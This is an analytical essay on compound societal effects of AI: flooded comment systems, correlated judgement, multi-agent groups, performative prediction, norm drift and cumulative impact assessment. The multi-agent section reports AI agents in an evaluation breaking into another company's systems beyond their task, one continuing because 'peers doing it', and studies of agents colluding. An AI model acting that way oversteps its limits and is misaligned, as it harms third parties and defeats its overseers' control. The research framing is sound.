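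Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that many public bodies are vulnerable in this way. Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed rule used to take enough effort that staff could keep up with reading the submissions. AI removes most of that effort, but the law often still requires officials to accept every submission. Each person has a reason to send more to get noticed, which slows the process for everyone. Tests of a model's individual outputs would find nothing wrong, because none of the submissions needs to be false or offensive.

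The obvious defences have drawbacks. If the office uses AI to sort the filings, its mistakes will help determine who gets a hearing. Software that detects AI-written text is less reliable when the text has been lightly edited, and a strict filter would reject filings from some real citizens. Fees and more complicated forms would reduce the volume, but they would first deter the people with the least time and money.

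The March 2026 draft of the same paper, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, identifies a problem that verifying every sender's identity would not solve. Officials have often treated a well-argued letter as a rough sign that the writer cares or knows about the issue, but that sign becomes unreliable once assistants write most letters. The draft suggests replacing some open comment periods with panels of randomly chosen citizens, or with platforms where people vote on short statements, as in Anthropic's exercise with Polis. Both would be harder to flood, but organisers would still have to check that participants were real people.

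The evidence for this argument is weaker than the reasoning. Neither of the following cases shows many harmless AI assistants overwhelming an office. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. This shows how easily an office can become overloaded, but the activists didn't use AI. In January 2024, robocalls with an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and led to an investigation across several states. These calls used AI, but they were a single deliberate deception.

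Offices can also use AI to work faster. If new software raised the imaginary office's capacity by 10%, to 1,100 filings a week, the backlog would stop growing. The outcome depends on whether capacity grows as quickly as the number of filings.

### Losing expertise and independent judgment

Some institutions rely on people making different mistakes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If eleven people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all eleven follow the same AI model, and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that people have never been fully independent, since they read the same newspapers, but worry that AI assistants influence far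 more daily decisions than a newspaper does, and do so in private, where nobody else can challenge an error.

A more accurate model could still improve the result. If the shared model were right 80% of the time, the eleven people would do better by following it than by voting independently, but their vote would no longer correct the model's errors.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue more broadly that the design of AI systems erodes the expertise, accountable decisions and human relationships that institutions such as courts, universities and the press depend on. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they believe that most of the damage comes from AI working as intended. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, explains that expertise might suffer because institutions pass on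 knowledge slowly from one generation of staff to the next, and handing the thinking to a machine interrupts this process.

Automating the same task in many places could produce a threshold effect. Suppose junior recruiters learn to judge foreign diplomas by reading applications. If one hospital automates the task, it can still hire an experienced recruiter from elsewhere. But if nearly all hospitals automate it, few people will gain the experience, and the shortage may become visible only when the current experts retire.

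Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", but this mechanism doesn't support so strong a claim. The effect on expertise depends on which tasks an institution hands over. Officials learn little from removing duplicate filings, so leaving that to software would do little harm to their expertise and might give them more time for difficult cases. The argument is more convincing for tasks that train the people who will later have to supervise the machines.

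### Groups of AI agents

AI systems can affect each other through the people and offices that deal with them, but AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text, increasingly also deal with one another directly. Großmann argues that aligning each agent does not guarantee that the group is aligned, and that even an aligned group may cause harm when it deals with people and institutions. Developers who rely on tests of a single model to justify releasing many copies of it are therefore assuming, without having shown it, that the copies will also be safe together.

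The argument depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system's actions have good consequences, then a group of agents that does harm contains misaligned agents by definition. Großmann rejects this use of the word because it lets people label any bad outcome as misalignment after the fact. He prefers to judge a system against a target fixed in advance. That definition leaves open whether agents that each meet their target will also behave well as a group.

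He cites several experiments from 2026. Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and compared single agents with organisations of several agents. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the constitution's ethical principles. De Marzo and colleagues studied how opinions spread among agents, and counted an agent as aligned if it kept its default position. They found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite position.

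Two other studies suggest that a group's results depend on how its agents interact. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk in private. Some then pursued conflicting goals, which reduced the group's performance. However, agents that discussed colluding did not always collude. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents took turns could substantially alter the group's decision.

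Großmann points out that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This caveat matters most for the experiment by Shen and colleagues, which is otherwise the closest to his claim. If the single agents already broke some of the principles, the organisations may have amplified an existing fault. In the opinion experiment, an agent that leaves its default position after hearing from others is not clearly failing, because it may be doing what a sensible person would do. Together, the studies are good evidence that tests of single agents are a poor guide to how groups behave, but weaker evidence that perfectly aligned agents would form a harmful group.

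One incident suggests that conformity can matter outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Großmann quotes one agent that wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". That stated reason may not be the real cause of the agent's behaviour. The incident also doesn't show aligned agents forming a misaligned group, because each participant was already going beyond its task.

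An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on riots shows how a group like this can behave in ways that separate tests of its members don't predict. Suppose one agent out of 100 will start an attack unprompted. A second will join if it sees one other agent attacking, a third if it sees two, and so on up to the last. In separate tests, 99 of the agents refuse to attack, but when they are together, all 100 attack. If the second agent waited until it saw two others attacking, the attack would stop at one agent, even though the results of the separate tests would be the same.

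Having more agents also makes it more likely that at least one will start. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of starting, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Großmann similarly argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for systems that people use millions of times.

Still, the fault in this example lies in the individual agents. An assessor could find it by testing each agent alongside simulated agents that are already misbehaving, and developers could train the agents not to join in. Some failures that seem to come from combining agents may therefore result from testing them alone when they will work together.

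That answer does not work for the overloaded office. Each of the twenty assistants helps its users submit filings they are entitled to submit, so testing any one assistant would reveal no fault. To prevent the backlog, an assistant would need information on how busy the office was and would sometimes have to put other people's filings ahead of its own user's. This example is the clearest support for Großmann's claim, and it doesn't depend on any of the experiments.

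Developers could respond by setting a target for the group. If each of the twenty assistants limited itself to 15 extra filings a week, the office would receive exactly 1,000, about the most it could handle. Großmann replies that collective alignment only moves the problem, because the group will in turn interact with other groups and with institutions that change. He is right that the limit would need revising whenever a new assistant appeared or the office lost staff. But it would keep the backlog from growing in the meantime, and someone could set it only by looking at all twenty assistants together.

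## Checking whether a system changes the people it serves

The overloaded office had a fixed capacity, so an assessor could compare the number of filings with it. A norm isn't fixed, because the people who hold it may change after using the system. If office workers in Osaka stop expecting an apology, a blunt draft that used to be wrong becomes acceptable, and a test of the assistant will show an improvement. The assessor then needs to find out whether the assistant learned the norm or the workers got used to the assistant.

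### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this loop with a simple model of one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the software sends the officer to a neighbourhood chosen at random, with probability proportional to the incidents on record there. Any crime the officer sees goes on the record, but crimes in the other neighbourhood do not.

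Suppose an officer sees a crime on 10% of visits to neighbourhood A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all of them. Once B has 60% of the records, it gets 60% of the patrols and produces about 62% of the new records, which raises its share further. If the two crime rates are equal, the patrols settle on a split that depends on chance and the starting records, so the software does not detect that the rates are the same.

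A simulation of two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, used historical records and estimates of drug use. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

The proposed fix is to discard incidents in proportion to how often officers visit. If 90% of patrols go to A and the rest to B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Both records then grow at 0.09 times the local crime rate, so the difference in patrols no longer biases them. In the simulations, patrols settled near the right split. However, the fix assumes that officers and residents record crime in line with its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful.

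The fix is possible because patrols in this model distort the crime records but do not affect crime itself, so there is a true rate to recover. An email assistant, however, may change the norm as well as the evidence about it. Correcting the evidence would then show what people expect now, which may differ from what they expected before the assistant was introduced.

### When a prediction changes its own target

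Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible fit to the data it brings about:

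θ\* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ\*).

Retraining a stable model leaves the model unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all possible models after accounting for how people would respond to each one.

Developers often retrain whenever the data change, and under some conditions this leads to a stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. Roughly, retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the loss has the right shape and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model.

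A stable model can make accurate forecasts without being optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. If it forecast a 50% default rate for everyone, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would default. Each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the actual default rate 0.3 points in the same direction.

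| | Forecasts for the two groups | Real default rates | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable model | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal model | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.225 |

The stable forecasts come true exactly. The optimal forecasts are exaggerated, but they push the groups further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. Neither model accounts for whether the borrowers are better off.

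Stable models, which retraining no longer changes, can also be as bad as possible by the developer's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an example in which a model has one setting, θ, between −1 and 1. The data respond to the model by moving to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining finds the best fit to the data produced under the previous model, which is always three quarters of the old setting, so θ goes from 1 to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. But once the data have responded to the new model, its loss is −0.25θ², which rises with each round of retraining from −0.25 towards 0, its highest possible value.

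Miller and colleagues propose estimating how people respond to different models and choosing a model with those responses in mind. This makes sense for forecasting election margins, one of their examples, but it is risky for norms. A developer who knew how people would respond to each assistant could choose the one that made them easiest to satisfy.

### A norm that moves while the model learns it

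Großmann applies this theory to alignment under the name "performative target shift", which means that an AI system changes the norms or preferences people use to judge it. In his example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. An assistant that once seemed presumptuous would then seem helpful without having changed.

An example with invented numbers shows how a test could miss this. A community rates a behaviour, such as opening a refusal with an apology, at +1. The model's default rating is −1. In each round, the ratings of people who use the model move 10% of the way towards the model's. Developers then retrain the model on the new ratings, which closes half of the remaining gap.

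| Round | Community's rating | Model's default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Long run | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A test at the end would show a perfect match between the model and the community, even though the community's norm has moved by 0.36. The model moved more than the norm did, so a developer could truthfully report that the model had adapted to the community. The end point is also stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, but that means little, because any rating on which people and the model agreed would be stable.

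If people close a share a of the gap in each round and the model then closes a share b of what remains, the community's total movement is

initial gap × a / (a + b − ab).

If *a* is 10%, a model that closed the whole gap after every round would leave the community at +0.80, while one that closed only 10% of the gap each time would leave it at −0.05. So a developer who updates a model slowly lets it change people more, even if the model ends up matching them just as well.

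In the illustration, nothing pulls people back toward their original view. If the community recovered a little of that view in each round, perhaps because older colleagues kept insisting on apologies, both sides would end up at +1 and the shift would be temporary. On Bicchieri's account, social norms are more vulnerable to lasting shifts than moral convictions, because people have less reason to resume a practice once others have stopped expecting it.

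### Bias that grows between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer than most research to running such a loop with real people. In the first experiment, 50 participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

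The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Its bias stayed at 3% when the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias added, but it classified every array as sad when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. Always giving the most common answer scores best when the input doesn't help predict the label. Models trained on survey answers may also learn to do this.

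New participants then judged each array, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began working with it, the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for each array were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. So they had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces. When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. When the researchers kept the network but told participants it was a person, the bias still grew, but by less, so part of the effect came from how people regarded AI.

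The experiment passed a bias from people to a network and then to other people, but it did not retrain the network on the last group's answers. The task also had a correct answer, and an accurate AI improved people's judgements. In a dispute over etiquette, developers would have to decide whose etiquette is correct before they could train a model on correct labels.

### Better stories that resemble each other

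Experiments on writing show how individual gains can come with collective losses. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no help, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

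Writers who could request five ideas produced stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories written without help. The least creative writers, as measured by a word-association test, gained most, while the most creative gained little. But each story also became more similar to the others written under the same conditions, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale when writers could request one idea and by 0.72 when they could request five. These increases are small, but similarity scores among the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

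A writer who wants a better story should therefore use the AI's ideas, even if readers would prefer a more varied library. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, and it has the same form as the case of the two hospitals choosing the more accurate hiring program. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that when AI did more of the creative work, each story mixed more genres, 4.1 on average against 3.5 without AI. But more of the stories were fantasy, mystery or science fiction, and fewer drew on personal experience. A collection can therefore have less of some kinds of writing even as each piece in it becomes more varied.

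The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues on Indian and American writers gives the best indication of which way writing shifts. Besides the emails, participants wrote about a favourite food, celebrity and festival. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. When only the Indians had suggestions, their texts moved towards the Americans' unaided writing. When only the Americans had them, their texts moved about half as far towards the Indians' unaided writing.

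Part of the change was in content. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No unaided Indian writer chose sushi, but three with suggestions did. Unaided essays on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones contained more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The Indian writers' vocabulary also became as varied as the Americans', which hardly changed. Corrected grammar did not explain why the two groups' writing converged.

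As with the Japanese emails, the texts could have become more alike even if the writers' tastes hadn't changed, since about half of the text that Indian participants submitted with assistance came straight from the model. The reported certainty is also too high, because the main test treated 2,784 pairs of unaided essays as independent even though only 53 people wrote them.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily, is more closely related to social norms. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophantic replies could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more inclined to trust and prefer the AI. If that preference entered the training data, developers would record it as a success. However, people's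 willingness to repair a conflict in a study is limited evidence of what they would do after a real quarrel.

### How alike are different models?

If every assistant makes similar suggestions, people can't avoid their influence by switching assistants. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They measured how similar the replies were in meaning by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. For a single model, the average similarity between replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

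When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a phone case. Two models wrote the same motto, at least seven words long, for a page about success and wealth, although both are from the same company's Qwen family.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a proper comparison. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.11 figure as only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61%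 of the same-request pairs in the original study.

Much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question, but that doesn't explain all of it. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, which is the main gap. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who plans to measure human norms later and compare them with a model's may have the same problem.

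### What would make a change last

A person who accepts an AI's draft one day can still write in her own way the next. For a norm to change, both her unaided conduct and what other people expect of her would have to change. Neither Doshi and Hauser nor Agarwal and colleagues asked assisted writers to repeat the task without help. Glickman and Sharot's participants did carry the bias they learned from the network over to faces it had not yet judged for them, which is closer to lasting influence. But in the trials before they interacted with the network, their slight tendency to answer "sad" had faded with practice. If the learned bias faded in the same way once the network was gone, it would have no lasting effect on society.

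Changes outside the laboratory may last longer, but their causes are harder to identify. Utami and Sasano analyzed research papers and found that traces of writers' native languages faded mostly before chatbots existed. Everyday norms also became more permissive in many societies over the two decades between the surveys. A rise in blunt emails after 2023 could continue an older trend, even if an AI assistant wrote all of them.

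### Borrowing, variety and model collapse

One reply is that cultures have always borrowed from one another. The food suggestions are examples, since pizza came to America from Italy and sushi from Japan. People often want what they borrow, and they adapt it. If the staff of an office in Osaka dropped long apologies because they found them tiresome, they would not need protection from that change.

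Convergence is not always a loss, because people can borrow from other cultures. But borrowing is a less convincing defense when the influence runs mostly one way and people don't notice it. The Indian writers had not asked for an American style, and the inline suggestions gave them no way to tell the model what they wanted. Glickman and Sharot also report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

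Developers can also make models' replies more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on twelve topics and fifteen models, and all five increased the measured variety of the replies. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but that increase could have been due to chance. They did not test the quality of the replies. Variety is more useful to a novelist than to an employee writing to refuse her boss's request, who needs one draft that follows her office's norm.

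A separate worry is that models will increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Suppose 2 in 100 emails open with a rare, old-fashioned apology, and each new model learns from 100 emails written by the last. The chance that none of those 100 contains the apology is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once it is missing, later models have no examples to relearn it from. Rare expressions tend to disappear this way, and errors build up. Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse in 2024.

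Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on discarding the human data. If developers keep the original emails and add the new ones, the rare apology stays in the training data no matter how many generations of models follow. This is a strong reply because developers have good reason to keep high-quality human text.

It doesn't prevent target shift, however. If the developers in the earlier illustration had trained only on ratings from real people, the ratings collected in round five would still have averaged 0.64, because the people giving them had already changed. Older ratings would keep the model closer to +1, but they would do so even if the community had changed its mind for reasons of its own. To choose between old and new data, developers need to know why the norm changed.

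### Separating AI's influence from other change

Surveys before and after release can't show what would have happened without the assistant. In the notation of performative prediction, releasing a single model reveals only one D(θ), so measuring the model's influence requires comparing what people do under different models. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting when a model's own predictions cause drift in a stream of data.

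For email, the most informative test would randomly assign similar offices an assistant that writes direct drafts, one that writes apologetic drafts, or no assistant. After a year, researchers would ask everyone to write a refusal without an assistant. The results might look like these invented ones.

| Offices | Refusals with an apology before | Refusals with an apology after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
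| No assistant | 80% | 75% |
| Apologetic drafts | 80% | 76% |
| Direct drafts | 80% | 70% |

Here 5 points of the decline would have happened anyway, and the direct drafts added another 5. An existing trend could not easily explain why the offices diverged, each toward the style of the drafts it happened to receive. Sakai and colleagues have already compared direct and indirect drafts within a session, so this test would add the year's wait and the unaided writing.

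The offices would need to have little contact, because if workers whose assistant writes direct drafts often emailed those without an assistant, both groups might become blunter and the comparison would understate the effect. Researchers should also question people who receive the emails but never use an assistant. If those people no longer expect an apology, and believe that their colleagues don't either, the norm has changed along with the writing. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers could take the assistant away and test again some months later.

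Companies often release a product in one country or language at a time. If bluntness increased soon after the assistant reached each place, whatever the year, that would suggest the assistant caused the increase. If bluntness increased everywhere at once, or began increasing before the assistant arrived, another cause would be more likely. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a random release, which is rare, because a company may release a product first where habits are already changing.

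Each of these comparisons needs a record of the norm from before the release, which Schaeffer and colleagues' experience suggests will be hard to reconstruct afterwards. With that record, an assessor could score the assistant against both the old norm and the current one. In the illustration, the assistant would be 0.36 away from the old norm and would match the current one. The gap would be the same whether or not the workers were glad to have stopped apologising, so the assessor would still have to ask them.

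## Assessing many systems together and watching them after release

A hospital sees only its own applicants and the maker of an email assistant sees only its own users, so neither can see the combined effects of many systems. People who assess mines, roads and housing estates have had the same problem for more than fifty years, because projects that each do little harm to a river can ruin it together. Their method, cumulative effects assessment, starts with the river and then identifies everything that affects it.

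The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* divides the work into six steps, which come down to the following.

1. Choose what to protect, such as a fish stock or a community's access to hunting land. Assessors call this a valued component.
2. Establish its baseline, including how its condition has changed over the years.
3. List the past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions that affect it.
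4. Add up the effects and compare the total with a limit.
5. Decide who must reduce the harm and who will keep monitoring.

Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year, and farms and towns already discharge 97. A new factory would add 5. Its owner could truthfully call this small compared with what the farms discharge, but it would bring the total to 102 tonnes. The association's 2017 practice note, *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, therefore tells assessors to consider a project's effects "in addition to" those of other actions, not "compared to" them.

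### The American rule and its removal

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Act specifies little about what to include, so the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued detailed regulations in November 1978. They defined a cumulative impact as what an action adds to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them. Under this definition, such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time". Both a thousand wells drawing on one aquifer and a thousand slightly biased hiring screeners fit that description.

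Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, report that the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to consider cumulative impacts under the National Environmental Policy Act from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. In February 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act and told agencies to avoid the concept in their own rules. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Council said it had no authority to bind other agencies once the president had revoked a 1977 order. A month later the Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

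In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal board that approves railways for not analysing the extra drilling at one end of the route and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving, and that judges should defer to the agency on how far its analysis should extend.

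Lawyers disagree about how much cumulative assessment survives the decision. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the decision curtails it, because assessment now depends on an agency's jurisdiction rather than on what the agency can foresee. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of later rulings, notes that the Court did not specifically address cumulative effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) calls a departure from cumulative analysis possible but "not a given". At least one later ruling points towards narrower assessment. According to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026), an appeals court held that the Forest Service did not have to evaluate a separate housing development together with a mine. Agencies may still consider wider effects if they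 choose.

The Court reasoned in part that other agencies would examine the separate projects in their own reviews. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence for this, and that more projects may soon be exempt from review. Even if every project were reviewed accurately, nobody would have to add up the results. Critics find the same gap in AI assessments. Kranz and Perls also warn that the decision blurs the line between separate projects and "segmentation", where an agency splits one project into parts so that each looks harmless. A software company could do much the same by releasing an assistant's functions one at a time.

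### Common in law, weak in practice

Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, found such rules in the environmental laws of 113 of the 195 countries they examined, and in ten international agreements. But they describe implementation as poor and expect the laws to do little about cumulative harm unless implementation improves.

One reason is that these assessments were required long before governments explained how to do them. The American and Canadian governments published step-by-step guidance only in the late 1990s, about twenty years after the American definition, and by then the lack of an established procedure had become a central issue in lawsuits. The science is also hard. Damage may appear far from its source or years later, and a lake that has withstood pollution for decades may suddenly deteriorate.

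In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig blamed much of the weakness of these assessments on tying them to individual projects. A company that wants permission for a mine has little reason to investigate the whole valley. They also criticised assessors for focusing on project approval and knowing too little about the thresholds beyond which damage becomes serious.

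This record is evidence against simply adding a question about other systems to every AI assessment form. An employer filling in the form wants approval for its own screener, just as the mining company wants approval for its mine. Assessing a whole region at once suits the problem better, though Nelson and Shirley say countries seldom do it.

### A city's entry-level hiring market

Suppose a city wants to know whether hiring software is keeping people out of their first jobs. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps are the ones an environmental assessor would follow.

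The city first chooses what to protect, ideally with help from job seekers and employers. It could track the share of first-time job seekers who apply for 20 entry-level jobs within six months and get no interview. This is a better indicator than total employment, because shared software can shut out the same people year after year without changing the number of jobs. Suppose the share was 8% before most employers bought screening software. The city would also want figures for several earlier years, because a recession could raise the share too.

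Next, the city lists everything that affects the indicator. Screening software belongs on the list. So do chatbots that write applications, because they increase the number each employer receives, and software that does junior staff's work, because it reduces vacancies. The list should also include software that employers have ordered but not yet switched on, and causes unrelated to AI, such as a new apprenticeship scheme.

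The employers, the vendors and the tax office each hold part of the data. A statistics office could link their records, if the law allowed it, using a code in place of each applicant's name. The city could start without any of these organizations by paying 2,000 job seekers to keep a diary of their applications, and repeating this with a new group each year. With groups of that size, a rise from 8% to 12% would be about four times the standard error and therefore very unlikely to be chance. A rise from 8% to 9% would be hardly larger than the standard error, so the city could easily miss it. The diaries would show whether the same people were failing everywhere, but not which software was responsible. To get a baseline, the city would have to start before most employers had automated.

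The limit is a political choice. The council might decide that at 10% vendors must report how many applicants have been rejected by several of their customers, and that at 12% employers must act. For example, it could require recruiters to read a random tenth of the applications that their software ranks low. An applicant ranked low at all 20 employers would have a 10% chance of having an application read if only one employer did this, and an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) if all 20 did. Recruiters who now read the top third of applications would have a fifth more to read. An application that is read may still not lead to an interview, so the city would have to check whether the 12% fell.

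A precaution that achieves little at one hospital can therefore work well when every employer takes it. That is a good reason to assess the market as a whole, even if no one can predict exactly how much harm the software will do.

### Where the comparison with a lake breaks down

Entry-level hiring is one of the easier cases to assess, because most people look for a first job near home and an assessor can count interviews. The norm for refusing a boss's request is much harder to assess this way.

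| | Lake | Entry-level hiring | Refusing a boss's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region | The land that drains into it | Commuting distance, apart from remote jobs | None, since colleagues may be on three continents |
| Unit | Tonnes of phosphorus | People without an interview | No agreed unit |
| Limit | What the lake can absorb | What the council will tolerate | Unclear, since some people may welcome the change |
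| Who can act | The authority that issues permits | The city, the state and employers | Mostly the software companies |

Models also change faster than assessors work. A vendor might replace the model behind its screener several times while the city is still collecting baseline data. The city's indicator would still work, because it measures what happens to people rather than how a particular model performs. But to explain a jump in the indicator, analysts would need vendors to record the date of every model change.

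The most serious problem for norms is the lack of a unit. Counting polite phrases, as Sakai and colleagues did, measures only wording. A survey based on Bicchieri's definition could measure what share of an office's staff believe their colleagues expect an apology. That would be a usable indicator, but the assessor still wouldn't know whether a fall from 80% to 60% was harmful. People may also lower their standards for a lake after years of algae, but a chemist can still measure its phosphorus against the old limit. An assessor of norms has no such independent check, because people's standards are the thing being measured.

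### Trying it out in a simulation

A simulation could reveal some compound effects before real applicants suffer them. A researcher programs imaginary job seekers and employers with rules to follow and watches what happens to the market. Instead of writing the rules, some researchers now have language models play the people.

It is hard to know whether to believe a simulation's forecast, because simulations with different assumptions can match the same records. Suppose 5% of a city's employers used screening software in the first year and 10% in the second. In one simulation, another 5% of employers adopt it each year, and in a second, the number doubles each year because employers copy one another. Both match the records, but by the fifth year the first predicts 25% and the second 80%. More years of data would show which is closer, but waiting for them would leave the assessor with little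 use for the forecast.

Language models tend to simulate people from different societies as too alike, so they are a poor guide to thresholds, which can depend on a few unusual individuals, as in the example of the 100 agents. The model playing the applicants may also overlook the same things as the model that screens them. Simulations are more useful for working out what to measure, such as whether employers copy one another, than for forecasting how a market will turn out.

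### Watching after release

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities calls the assessment of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It recommends field tests that start small and gradually expand, as drug trials do. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, which followed a conference in May 2026.

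A drug trial can start with a few patients because one patient's reaction usually doesn't depend on how many others take the drug, but compound effects depend on how many systems are in use. In the overloaded office example, the first fifteen assistants caused no lasting backlog. Releasing a screener to 5% of employers in every city might therefore reveal almost nothing about its combined effect. Releasing it to nearly all the employers in one city would reveal much more, and other cities could still refuse it. But the people of that city would bear the risk, so they should have a say in whether it happens.

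Developers can also publish data on how people use their products, but the Consensus lists privacy and the lack of good ways to share such data as obstacles. A company's records usually stop when the conversation ends, so they can show that a million people asked for help with a job application but not how many got an interview. Public sources sometimes give an earlier warning. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported on it.

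Shared incident reporting, modelled on aviation, where competing manufacturers pool their accident data, works best for events that somebody recognises as a failure. But if twenty employers each reject the same applicant, none of them sees an incident to report. For slow effects like this, asking the people affected works better. The Consensus cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported in the past year that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes. Researchers could make that estimate without knowing which tools the offenders had used, and the city's diaries would work in the same way.

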